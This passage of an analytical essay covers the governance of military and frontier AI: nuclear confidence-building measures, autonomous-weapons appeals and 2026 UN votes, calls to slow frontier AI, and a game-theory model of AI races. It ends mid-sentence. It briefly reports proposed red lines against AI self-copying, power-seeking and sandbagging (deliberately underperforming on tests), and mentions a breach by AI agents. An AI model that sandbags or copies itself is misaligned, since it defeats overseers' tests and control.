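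Gryazin calls the Rome Declaration "a useful starting point" and thinks a treaty deserves serious consideration, but he expects negotiations to take a long time and would not wait for them. He mainly argues that the nuclear and AI arms races need different instruments, because states can count nuclear weapons and eventually eliminate them, whereas AI is already spread through intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. He therefore wants states to adapt existing tools of nuclear diplomacy, such as hotlines, contacts between armed forces, and advance notice of missile launches and exercises. These measures can proceed alongside treaty talks and establish practices that a treaty could later build on.

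His model is the Vienna Document, under which European states, the United States and Canada exchange military information, announce large exercises and consult when tension rises. An AI version could begin with three voluntary steps:

1. States exchange their national principles on human control.
2. They give notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems.
3. They agree on procedures for communicating about AI incidents.

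He would take the nuclear questions to the existing talks among China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their common agenda should include how to treat AI-generated assessments in warning systems. He would limit European security talks to conventional forces and not ask for disclosure of nuclear systems. The five-power talks leave a gap because they exclude India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

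The Vienna Document also shows how such measures fail. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's procedure to ask Russia to explain the troops near their border. Russia did not answer, and invaded within two weeks. Confidence-building measures can prevent a war that neither side wants, but they do little against a government that has decided to start one. This limit matters less for AI in warning systems, because neither side wants a false alarm.

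Kimball is less patient with voluntary steps. He argues that national policies can change, so he wants legislation and enforceable prohibitions. He and Gryazin disagree less about the goal than about how much to expect from promises in the meantime. Gryazin's order of steps seems right to me for negotiations, but a reader may fairly suspect that governments will take the voluntary steps and stop there.

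The Pugwash workshop doubted that any single treaty would be enough. Its record suggests layering narrower rules, using legal bans for some uses and political commitments, technical standards, export controls or industry codes for others. Saltini similarly wants states to set thresholds for how far they integrate AI, and wants research to identify the riskiest uses.

The workshop record also says that governance should concentrate on the military application of AI "rather than attempting to regulate all AI development". This is in tension with the Rome Declaration's call for a general slowdown of frontier AI. Pugwash was a partner in that assembly, but the workshop record is not a consensus statement, so it doesn't show that the organisation contradicted itself. The workshop's approach is more practical for the nuclear demands, because nine governments control the nuclear systems and rules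 on them would be useful whether or not anyone slows frontier AI. But the record also notes that armed forces can adapt civilian AI, so rules on use alone would leave them tempted by ever more capable tools.

Politics may block a treaty before problems with verification do. The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Kimball says the five recognised nuclear powers had removed every passage that would have committed them to start disarmament negotiations. The summits on military AI, the second of which was held in Seoul, lack support from the United States, Russia and China.

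### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review avoids most of these problems, and former senior officials support the idea. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, signed the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Three Essential Steps for Reversing the Slide to Nuclear War* (2025). It points out that such reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification, and that each state can decide what to disclose. It also reports that the United States had recently completed one.

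Gryazin, who also signed that statement, says that because of AI, reviewers should also check whether someone could corrupt the data or the outputs, whether it is clear who is responsible for each step, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. A team might trace every route by which an AI output can influence a nuclear order, then feed in bad data and see where it stops. Gryazin wants states to repeat these reviews as the technology changes. The American case supports him, because that review ended by early 2025, at least a year before the commander of US nuclear forces called AI "integral" to his command's work.

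The armed forces would be assessing their own work, and nobody outside could tell a thorough review from a superficial one. A government could publish the review's date, its scope, and how many recommendations it had carried out, without describing any vulnerability. The Euro-Atlantic group asked the five recognised nuclear powers only to state publicly, before the 2026 NPT conference, that they were committed to such reviews.

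### Longer decision time

Rough arithmetic shows what can lengthen a leader's decision time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, detection and analysis take five, reaching the leader takes five, and sending the order and launching take another five. A leader who wants to fire before the missile lands has 15 minutes to decide. If AI cuts detection and analysis to two minutes, the leader has 18. But if the missile comes from a submarine and arrives in 12 minutes, the original procedure is three minutes too slow, and with AI the leader can launch in time only by deciding instantly.

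De-alerting means changing a force so that launching takes hours or days, for instance by storing warheads apart from missiles. The leader can then no longer fire before an attack arrives, so the missiles' flight time no longer limits the time to decide. This gains far more time than any program could. It also protects against false alarms of every kind, since a leader who has to wait will find out that no missile landed.

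Each nuclear-armed state could do this alone, and India has promoted a UN resolution on such steps since 1998. The measure is also one of the more verifiable protections against AI errors in nuclear warning, though it does not regulate AI. Rivals could check some forms of it, because inspectors can see whether a warhead is on a missile, while software cannot be checked this way.

Governments resist de-alerting because they fear losing their weapons in a first strike. A state with submarines at sea fears this less than one that relies on silos or trucks, especially if the latter believes that AI helps its enemy find the trucks. In a crisis, both sides might also rush to put their weapons back on alert, each reading the other's haste as preparation for an attack. An agreement to notify each other of changes in readiness would reduce that risk. A state unwilling to de-alert could still drop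 plans for prompt retaliation, as Kimball suggests, and give its leader explicit permission to wait.

### No cyberattacks on command systems

Pugwash's specialists listed agreements not to attack nuclear command systems among possible measures. Governments with capable cyber forces would have to order those forces to stay out of an agreed set of systems. Complying would be in their own interest, because a state that suddenly loses contact with its warning satellites may assume that missiles are on the way. But the agreement would be least reliable before a first strike, when it is most needed, because the attacker would want to blind its enemy.

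Checking compliance would be difficult even in peacetime. An intruder who is only gathering intelligence needs much the same access as one preparing sabotage, and few states would agree to stop gathering it. The victim may not know for weeks who broke in. States would also have to agree which shared satellites and networks count as nuclear.

AI could also cause an intrusion that no government ordered. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese security experts in an unofficial dialogue asked their governments to prepare for that case. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked. A denial over the new incident channel would help only if the other side had some reason to believe it, which is an argument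 for using the channel for small incidents first. Gryazin wants regular tests of hotlines for similar reasons.

States can carry out the remaining measures on their own. They can authenticate orders and data more strictly and refuse unannounced software updates, as Pugwash's specialists suggested. They can also put several barriers between AI tools and anything those tools are not authorized to access. Gryazin cites the July 2026 breach by OpenAI agents as a reason for such barriers, but notes that it does not show that a language model could penetrate a nuclear command system.

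## Judging the appeals against autonomous weapons

Nine governments control the world's nuclear weapons, but almost any army and some armed groups could field a small drone that picks its own targets. Researchers who want rules on such weapons therefore need far more governments to agree. Since 2013, these researchers have changed both what they ask for and why.

### How the request changed

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of roboticists, philosophers and arms control specialists, published an early appeal in October 2013. In it, more than 270 computer scientists, engineers and roboticists from 37 countries called for a ban on weapons that decide by themselves to use violent force. Their main reason was that they saw no scientific evidence that robots would, in the foreseeable future, identify targets accurately, understand a situation or judge whether an attack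 was proportionate. They also feared that rival systems would interact unpredictably and start or widen a conflict.

Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, both AI researchers, announced the best-known letter in July 2015 at IJCAI, a large AI conference, in Buenos Aires. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that the first signers included more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers, 14 of them current or past presidents of professional bodies, and more than 11,000 other people. Only about 13% of the first signers were therefore AI or robotics researchers. The total number of signers later passed 34,000.

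The 2015 signers asked for less than the 2013 group had. They wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", and the word "offensive" exempts the guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. They also gave a different reason. Improvements in machine vision weaken the 2013 argument, which depends on robots being incompetent, but strengthen the 2015 argument, which assumes that the weapons will work.

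In 2017 the heads of AI and robotics companies sent the CCW a letter, for which the Future of Life Institute lists 110 signers. They begged governments to find ways to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, but they never used the word "ban", though many headlines said they had demanded one. The 2018 pledge, with 5,218 signers, was firmer and ruled out developing, making, trading or using the weapons. Its signers said they were binding themselves because governments had not yet passed laws. A similar appeal, signed by 276 health professionals in 2019, drew on medicine's record of opposing inhumane weapons.

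By 2026 some of this effort had moved from collecting signatures to working with governments. The Rome Declaration omitted autonomous weapons. But that September the Future of Life Institute joined six governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and others in sponsoring a forum in New York, where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin in November.

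### The argument of 2015

The 2015 signers reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Armies could deploy autonomous weapons within years, not decades.
2. If any major military power pushes ahead, a global arms race is virtually inevitable.
3. The weapons need no rare or costly materials, so every significant power will mass-produce them, and they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
4. They will then reach the black market. Terrorists, dictators and warlords will use them for assassination, repression and the killing of ethnic groups.
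5. Governments should therefore prevent the race with a ban. Most AI researchers have no wish to build such weapons, just as most chemists and biologists have no wish to build theirs, and those two professions supported the treaties against them.

The signers deliberately set aside an older dispute over whether replacing soldiers with machines saves lives or makes it too easy to go to war. Their argument does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. It would hold even if the weapons were accurate, because assassins want accurate weapons.

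The third step weakens the fifth. Governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. If autonomous weapons need no such materials, they are alarming because they can spread easily, but a ban is also hard to enforce because inspectors have no obvious material to monitor.

The comparison with chemists is also weaker than it looks. A chemist can avoid working on nerve agents, but a researcher who teaches a car to recognise pedestrians produces knowledge that also helps a drone recognise soldiers, whatever their intentions. Researchers who refuse military work can deprive an army of some talent, but they can't keep the underlying methods away from anyone.

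### Could a ban hold?

Evan Ackerman, a robotics journalist, attacked the letter within days in *We Should Not Ban 'Killer Robots,' and Here's Why* (2015). He argued that no letter, UN declaration or treaty would prevent people from building armed autonomous robots, because the technology was already cheap and would keep improving for civilian reasons. He wanted engineers to work on making such robots behave ethically, and he thought the robots might cause fewer casualties than soldiers do.

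Russell, Max Tegmark and Walsh replied in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) that these hopes were inconsistent. They said Ackerman assumed that well-trained soldiers obey the laws of war so poorly that robots would do better, but also had to assume that dictators and terrorists would program their robots to obey those laws.

This is a good reply to the hope for ethical robots, but it doesn't show that a ban would hold. A better answer to Ackerman is that, although a hobbyist can build one armed robot in a garage, killing thousands of people takes thousands of reliable machines. Making those requires a factory, testing and suppliers, all of which a treaty could deny to most buyers. That answer was quite strong in 2015. It is weaker now because factories legally produce piloted drones by the million, and making them autonomous may take only a software update that anyone can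 copy.

The two sides argued again in 2017, after Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones recognise and kill politicians and students. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, objected that governments would develop defences, that something as simple as netting would stop such small drones, and that terrorists would struggle to get them in large numbers. The war in Ukraine only partly supports him. Both armies hang nets over roads, but small drones still kill soldiers and civilians.

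### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had set out the humanitarian case for these weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until its target is clearly identified. It also feels no fear or anger, and it can combine data from more sensors than a soldier could follow. Arkin cited a US military survey from Iraq in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", a program that blocks any attack that would break its coded rules. He did not claim that the technology was ready, and he favoured a moratorium until machines could meet the standard expected of soldiers.

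Supporters of a ban have to take Arkin's argument seriously, because the human record is poor, and if he is right a permanent ban would lead to more deaths. But the governor can only apply its rules to what the sensors detect. It is difficult to recognise that a frightened man who has dropped his rifle behind a wall is surrendering, even though a rule against attacking him is easy to write. The law of war also requires an attacker to avoid disproportionate civilian harm, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. That means weighing the expected harm against the military advantage, which depends on a commander's plans as well as on what a camera can see.

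Automated weapons have also made fatal mistakes. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq, one British and one American, killing three airmen. The system had classified the British jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had very little time to question the classification.

Machines also err together. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1% chance per day of wrongly attacking civilians, independently of the others. There would be about ten wrongful attacks a day, and rarely more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 drones replace them, all running the same software, with a 0.5% chance per day of a fault that affects them all. The average falls to five a day, which would vindicate Arkin. But the drones will do nothing wrong on most days, and about once in 200 days all 1,000 may attack civilians at once. Real faults would be less uniform than this,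 and engineers could limit how many drones fly with the same version. Still, the average error rate alone is a poor test of whether such a weapon is safe.

Arkin's argument is most convincing when the targets are radars, warships and tanks in places with few civilians, and least convincing when the machine has to judge people. Most of the 2026 appeals make roughly the same distinction.

### Where to draw the line, and how to check it

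Some months before the 2015 letter, Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz noted in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) that people use "autonomous" for three different things: how closely a human supervises the machine, how complex it is, and which task it performs. They counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can select and fire at incoming missiles under human supervision, because people react too slowly to do this themselves. They also described the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives into enemy radars it finds, without a person choosing which one. So one offensive autonomous weapon was already in service when the signers proposed to stop such weapons from appearing.

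Even a landmine fits a literal reading of the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, since it attacks whatever presses on its sensor. Anews notes that not all autonomous weapons rely on AI.

Campaigners have since stopped seeking a ban on every weapon that could be called autonomous. The ICRC asks governments to prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control and weapons that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* quotes ICRC official Cordula Droege: "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems." Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, also asked for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others.

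This resolves most of the difficulty that Scharre and Horowitz raised, because ship defences and probably the Harpy would face limits instead of a ban. A new difficulty is that a government could describe almost any drone as an anti-vehicle weapon, although it will kill whoever is inside the vehicle. Negotiators dealt with a similar problem in the 1997 mine ban treaty, which forbids mines designed to be set off by a person but does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Inspectors can usually tell the two apart.

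Inspectors could not tell by examining a drone whether it needs an operator's approval to attack. Two identical drones may differ only in that software setting, and a soldier might change it in the field. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two members of the 2013 group, suggested a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An army would record the sensor data and the human command behind each attack, and immediately give an international body a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If somebody later alleged that a machine had acted alone, the army could produce the record and inspectors could check it against the fingerprint. This would help a government that wants to prove its innocence, but would not expose one that denies having made the attack.

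### Chemical weapons and blinding lasers

The 2015 signers wrote that treaties had "successfully prohibited" chemical and biological weapons. This is mostly right for chemical weapons. Nearly every state has joined the 1993 convention, inspectors visit chemical plants, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria used chemical weapons after it joined. The record on biological weapons is worse. The 1972 treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, went on to run a secret programme that employed thousands of scientists, even though most biologists opposed such weapons.

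Blinding lasers are the more useful comparison, because CCW members banned them in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The ban seems to have held without an inspection system. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers to measure distance or disable sensors.

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre argues that a weapons ban has better prospects when people find the weapon horrible, when it offers little military advantage, when few countries have to cooperate and when the rule is clear. Bans without inspection have sometimes survived because each side feared that the other would retaliate in kind. Blinding lasers meet nearly all of these conditions, since armies had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. Autonomy in general meets few of them, because it is a feature of many weapons, it is very useful, and dozens of countries could add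 it. A ban that covered only machines that target people would be clearer and would require armies to give up less. It would still require more of them than the laser protocol did, because infantry are among the main targets in any land war.

### The forecasts of 2015 and the weapons of 2026

The signers were right about the timing. In 2021 UN investigators reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 and could attack without a data link to an operator. The investigators did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone.

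In Ukraine, the pressure towards autonomy comes largely from jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, often just before impact. Both armies have responded with what Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) calls "last-mile" drones, in which AI takes over the final approach. Typically, a pilot picks out a tank and the software steers the drone into it. Under the 2015 definition this is not an autonomous weapon, because a human selected the target. The same drone becomes one, with no change to its hardware, if it loses the tank in smoke and picks another by itself. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* adds that Ukrainian operators increasingly assign tasks to groups of drones instead of flying each one, though manufacturers expect that a person will still decide whether to strike.

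It is unclear how often weapons already select their own targets. As of August 2026, the UN and the ICRC had not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. By November, Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, was saying that "killer robots are already here". Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) said more cautiously that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflict zones, but not widely. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because video of a strike rarely shows whether a person approved it.

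The forecast about Kalashnikovs was half right. Cheap armed drones have spread to armies and armed groups on several continents, but people still steer most of them, so much of the harm that the signers feared from autonomous weapons has come from weapons under human control. Assassination is one example. In the Israeli operation that killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020, a sniper in another country reportedly operated a machine gun mounted on a pickup truck by remote control, with AI correcting its aim. There is no good public evidence yet of terrorists using fully autonomous weapons, or of anyone using them to kill members of an ethnic group.

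An arms race is easier to see. North Korea boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo system in the week before the November conference, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). But a race in autonomy is hard to separate from the general rush to buy drones, which would have happened anyway once Ukraine had shown what they could do.

The letter's largest omission was decision-support systems, which the 2018 pledge does not cover either. Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the *Guardian*. The signers focused on the moment of attack, but AI has so far had more effect on drawing up target lists.

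### What governments decided in 2026

On 25 August 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their 2023 appeal. They warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line", the targeting of humans by machines, and called the November conference the clearest path to binding rules. They also drew, at least indirectly, on the researchers' letters, saying, "Scientists and engineers developing these systems have themselves raised the alarm." The Los Angeles Times article *Race to rein in killer robots intensifies as AI weapons advance* quotes the statement.

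Most researchers who signed the open letters against autonomous weapons work on AI in general, and the company heads who signed the 2017 letter described their products as technology that others might turn into weapons. Engineers who build autonomous weapons have been much quieter. The researchers are a good source on what the technology can do and how easily it spreads, but a weaker one on what armies need.

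Two months later, on 29 October, 163 states voted for a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among nine that abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The totals have changed little, according to the figures in Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

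| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Stop Killer Robots |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Stop Killer Robots |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | UN General Assembly |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Excélsior |

The vote totals stayed flat, but there was some progress because the resolution asked for more. In 2025 it only asked CCW members to finish drafting the elements of an agreement, with a view to future negotiations. In 2026 about as many governments voted for the negotiations themselves. China's abstention fits what Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute Ifri calls calculated ambiguity, since China says it favours a binding agreement "when conditions have matured".

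The CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, so five opponents matter more there than 163 supporters. Its expert group had worked since 2023 on elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states accepted these elements as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 5 September the group agreed on a text that defines these weapons. The text gives governments a common starting point, though not yet a legal definition. According to RBC-Ukraine, the agreement came only after American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and had removed a requirement that a person check targets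 identified by AI before a strike.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was then weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his account of the wording is detailed and other reports agree on the result. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, the protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. The conference decided only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

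Accounts differ on who else resisted. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names only the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. Antena 3 adds Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, but also reports that European and NATO countries supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. France had joined 50 countries in October in calling human control over the use of force "urgent", though a government can hold that view and still prefer a non-binding text. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the United States had sought consensus.

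Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". She has a point, because the experts may now write the instrument itself, not just its possible elements. They may also recommend making it a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But any one member can still block the content, the legal status or the final adoption. The record of past hopes is not encouraging either. After the previous review conference, in December 2021, the ICRC (2021) regretted "missed opportunities" but said it was confident that governments would find a path to a binding instrument the following year.

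The CCW has adopted no new rules on the use of a weapon for about 30 years. Governments that wanted more went outside it and banned cluster munitions in 2008 through a treaty that did not need everyone's consent. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says states can agree on such treaties in 15 months, compared with the five years Washington had proposed for a non-binding text. Given the votes in New York, states could probably agree on a similar treaty for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out at first, but the treaty could still restrain its members' companies and armies and make such weapons less respectable elsewhere. Members that felt threatened by a country outside the treaty might leave it, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine ban treaty since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

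## Judging the appeals to slow or limit frontier AI

An agreement on frontier AI could begin with two countries, because American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the most capable models, whereas a useful treaty on autonomous weapons would need dozens. But both governments treat frontier AI as a source of national power, and experts disagree far more about its dangers than about those of nuclear weapons. The appeals also range from requests only for attention to calls for a ban.

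### What each appeal asks for

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, as Time reported. The statement called for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no specific action. The organisers hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried, so that each expert would know that others were too. Other signers included researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and ByteDance, the research chief of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence, and Ronald Arkin, who had argued that robots might fight more ethically than soldiers.

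Chinese and Western scientists made more specific requests in 2024. At a meeting in Beijing that March, they proposed red lines for AI systems. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* lists four of them: autonomous self-copying, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In Venice in September 2024, members of the same group asked for research on how states could verify each other's claims about safety. Their London statement of April 2026 was narrower and dealt with cyberattacks and biological misuse. The Chinese signers of the red lines included Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, and Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. People in such positions can probably get officials to listen, but their signatures do not commit the Chinese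 government.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, with more than 200 signers, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to have red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" in operation by the end of 2026. The deadline makes their request much easier to check, and by early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any such red lines. But the signers did not say what the red lines should be. This probably helped them collect names, but it left the hardest part to governments.

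A month later, more than 800 public figures signed a statement against superintelligence, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*. They included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser. The signatories wanted a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online guide. This is the strictest request of the group, but it would be hard to enforce. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, so a company could keep training larger models and maintain that none of them was superintelligent.

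*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, asked for less. It called on Washington to support international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Clarke calls this request vague. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defends the wording because people who think it is too early to slow down can still agree to prepare. There is a good argument for preparing early. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If he is even roughly right, governments that don't start developing the tools until they need a slowdown will not have them in time.

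The slowdown clause in the Rome Declaration, published two weeks earlier, asks for much the same tools. It addresses governments, companies and international organisations, not just Washington, and says openly that the tools are for a slowdown.

| Appeal | Request | Who has to act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Treat extinction from AI as a global priority | Nobody named | No action requested |
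| Chinese and Western scientists, March 2024 | Ban certain behaviours by AI systems | Governments and developers | A sandbagging system could pass the tests |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | Governments | The lines themselves |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists and the public accept it | Nobody named | No test for superintelligence |
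| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Enable a coordinated slowdown | Governments, companies, international organisations | No pace and no trigger |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Support work on tools for pacing | US government | When to use the tools |

In October 2026, 463 experts proposed an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and keep a record of failures, according to dpa-AFX.

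Company leaders have mostly signed the texts that would restrict their companies least. According to the online guide, Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company to sign the 2023 pause letter, which called for an actual halt. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines either, although some of their senior staff did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did sign *Pacing the Frontier*. The executives may still be sincere, since someone who believes that no company can safely stop alone has good reason to sign only texts that would bind everyone.

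### What AI researchers disagree about

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers when it appeared on 28 July, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Of these, 267 were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check about a quarter of the names. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324.

Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz, compared the number of signers at each company with its employee count on LinkedIn. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The share among researchers is probably higher, since the totals presumably include sales staff and lawyers. Senior people also signed at a higher rate. Anthropic supplied nearly half the names. Its chief executive had signed too, so its employees took little risk by signing. Almost nobody from Musk's xAI signed.

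These signers hold different views on slowing AI development. One OpenAI employee wrote that they were "not in favor of stopping" and looked forward to a galaxy shared with many superintelligences. Their colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Both could sign because the letter calls only for the option to slow down. It would therefore be wrong to report that more than 1,300 AI employees want AI development to slow down now.

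Researchers outside the companies disagree even more. Yann LeCun doubts that AI threatens human survival. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of that threat for many years, thinks the employees' letter understates it. He argues that "security measures" and "oversight" would be useless against a machine that kept improving itself, and that society should not build one. He says experts dispute whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that engineers would immediately close a bridge over a disagreement like that. But engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, and nobody has a reliable method for estimating the risk from superintelligence. That includes the researchers surveyed in late 2023, who split almost evenly on whether progress should be faster or slower.

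### The arms race as a game

Nearly all of these appeals assume that competition makes AI more dangerous and that stopping alone would put any competitor at too great a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both held back than if both raced. Whether two states are in this position depends on how likely they think a disaster is.

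As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two states each choose to race or to restrain their AI development. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both restrain and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A disaster would reduce each state's payoff by 10, and its probability is *p* if one state races and 2*p* if both do. The table gives a state's expected payoff for three values of *p*.

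| Outcome for one state | p = 0.05 | p = 0.15 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| It restrains alone | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Both race | 1 | −1 | −3 |

If the other state shows restraint, racing yields 4 − 10*p* and restraint yields 3, so racing is better when *p* is below 0.1. If the other state races, racing yields 2 − 20*p* and restraint yields −10*p*, so racing is better when *p* is below 0.2.

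Below 0.1, each state races no matter what the other does, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes. Above 0.2, each state holds back no matter what the other does. Between the two values, each state wants to do what the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will hold back if it is sure enough that the other will too.

A state should show restraint if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is more than 2 − 10*p*. This threshold is 80% when *p* is 0.12, 50% when *p* is 0.15, and 20% when *p* is 0.18.

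Verification matters most in this middle range because information alone can change what a state does. When *p* is above 0.2, a state holds back whatever it knows about its rival. Below 0.1, it races even if it is certain its rival has stopped, so an agreement would also need penalties. Inspections can still help there if the game goes on for many rounds. When *p* is 0.05, a state that cheats gains 0.5 in the first round, but if inspectors catch it and its rival starts racing too, it loses 2 in every round after that.

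Nobody can measure *p*, so governments act on their estimates of it. Suppose Washington puts it at 0.05 and Beijing at 0.15. Washington will race, and Beijing, expecting this, will race too, though it would have preferred an agreement. Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists might help by bringing the two estimates closer and showing each government what the other's experts believe. That seems a better argument for such statements than the number of signatories.

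The result also depends on how bad it is to lose the race. In a September 2026 essay, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. A state that holds this view might put the payoff for restraining alone at −8 instead of 0. With *p* at 0.15, it would have to be about 94% sure that its rival would also restrain itself, rather than 50%. So the more a state fears losing, the better the verification it needs, even if it fears a disaster no less than other states do.

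The game leaves out much, including the companies, partial slowdowns, and the chance that safety research will lower *p* over time. It is useful mainly for showing that the argument "they will race, so we must" holds only under some conditions.

### How a slowdown might be verified

Nuclear treaty inspectors can look for enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI is computing power. Training the largest models takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, and only a handful of factories can make the best ones. The data centres that house the chips are hard to hide. One with 100,000 chips, each needing about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, would draw 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can detect the construction, the power lines and the heat.

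Researchers have proposed a system that would work roughly like this:

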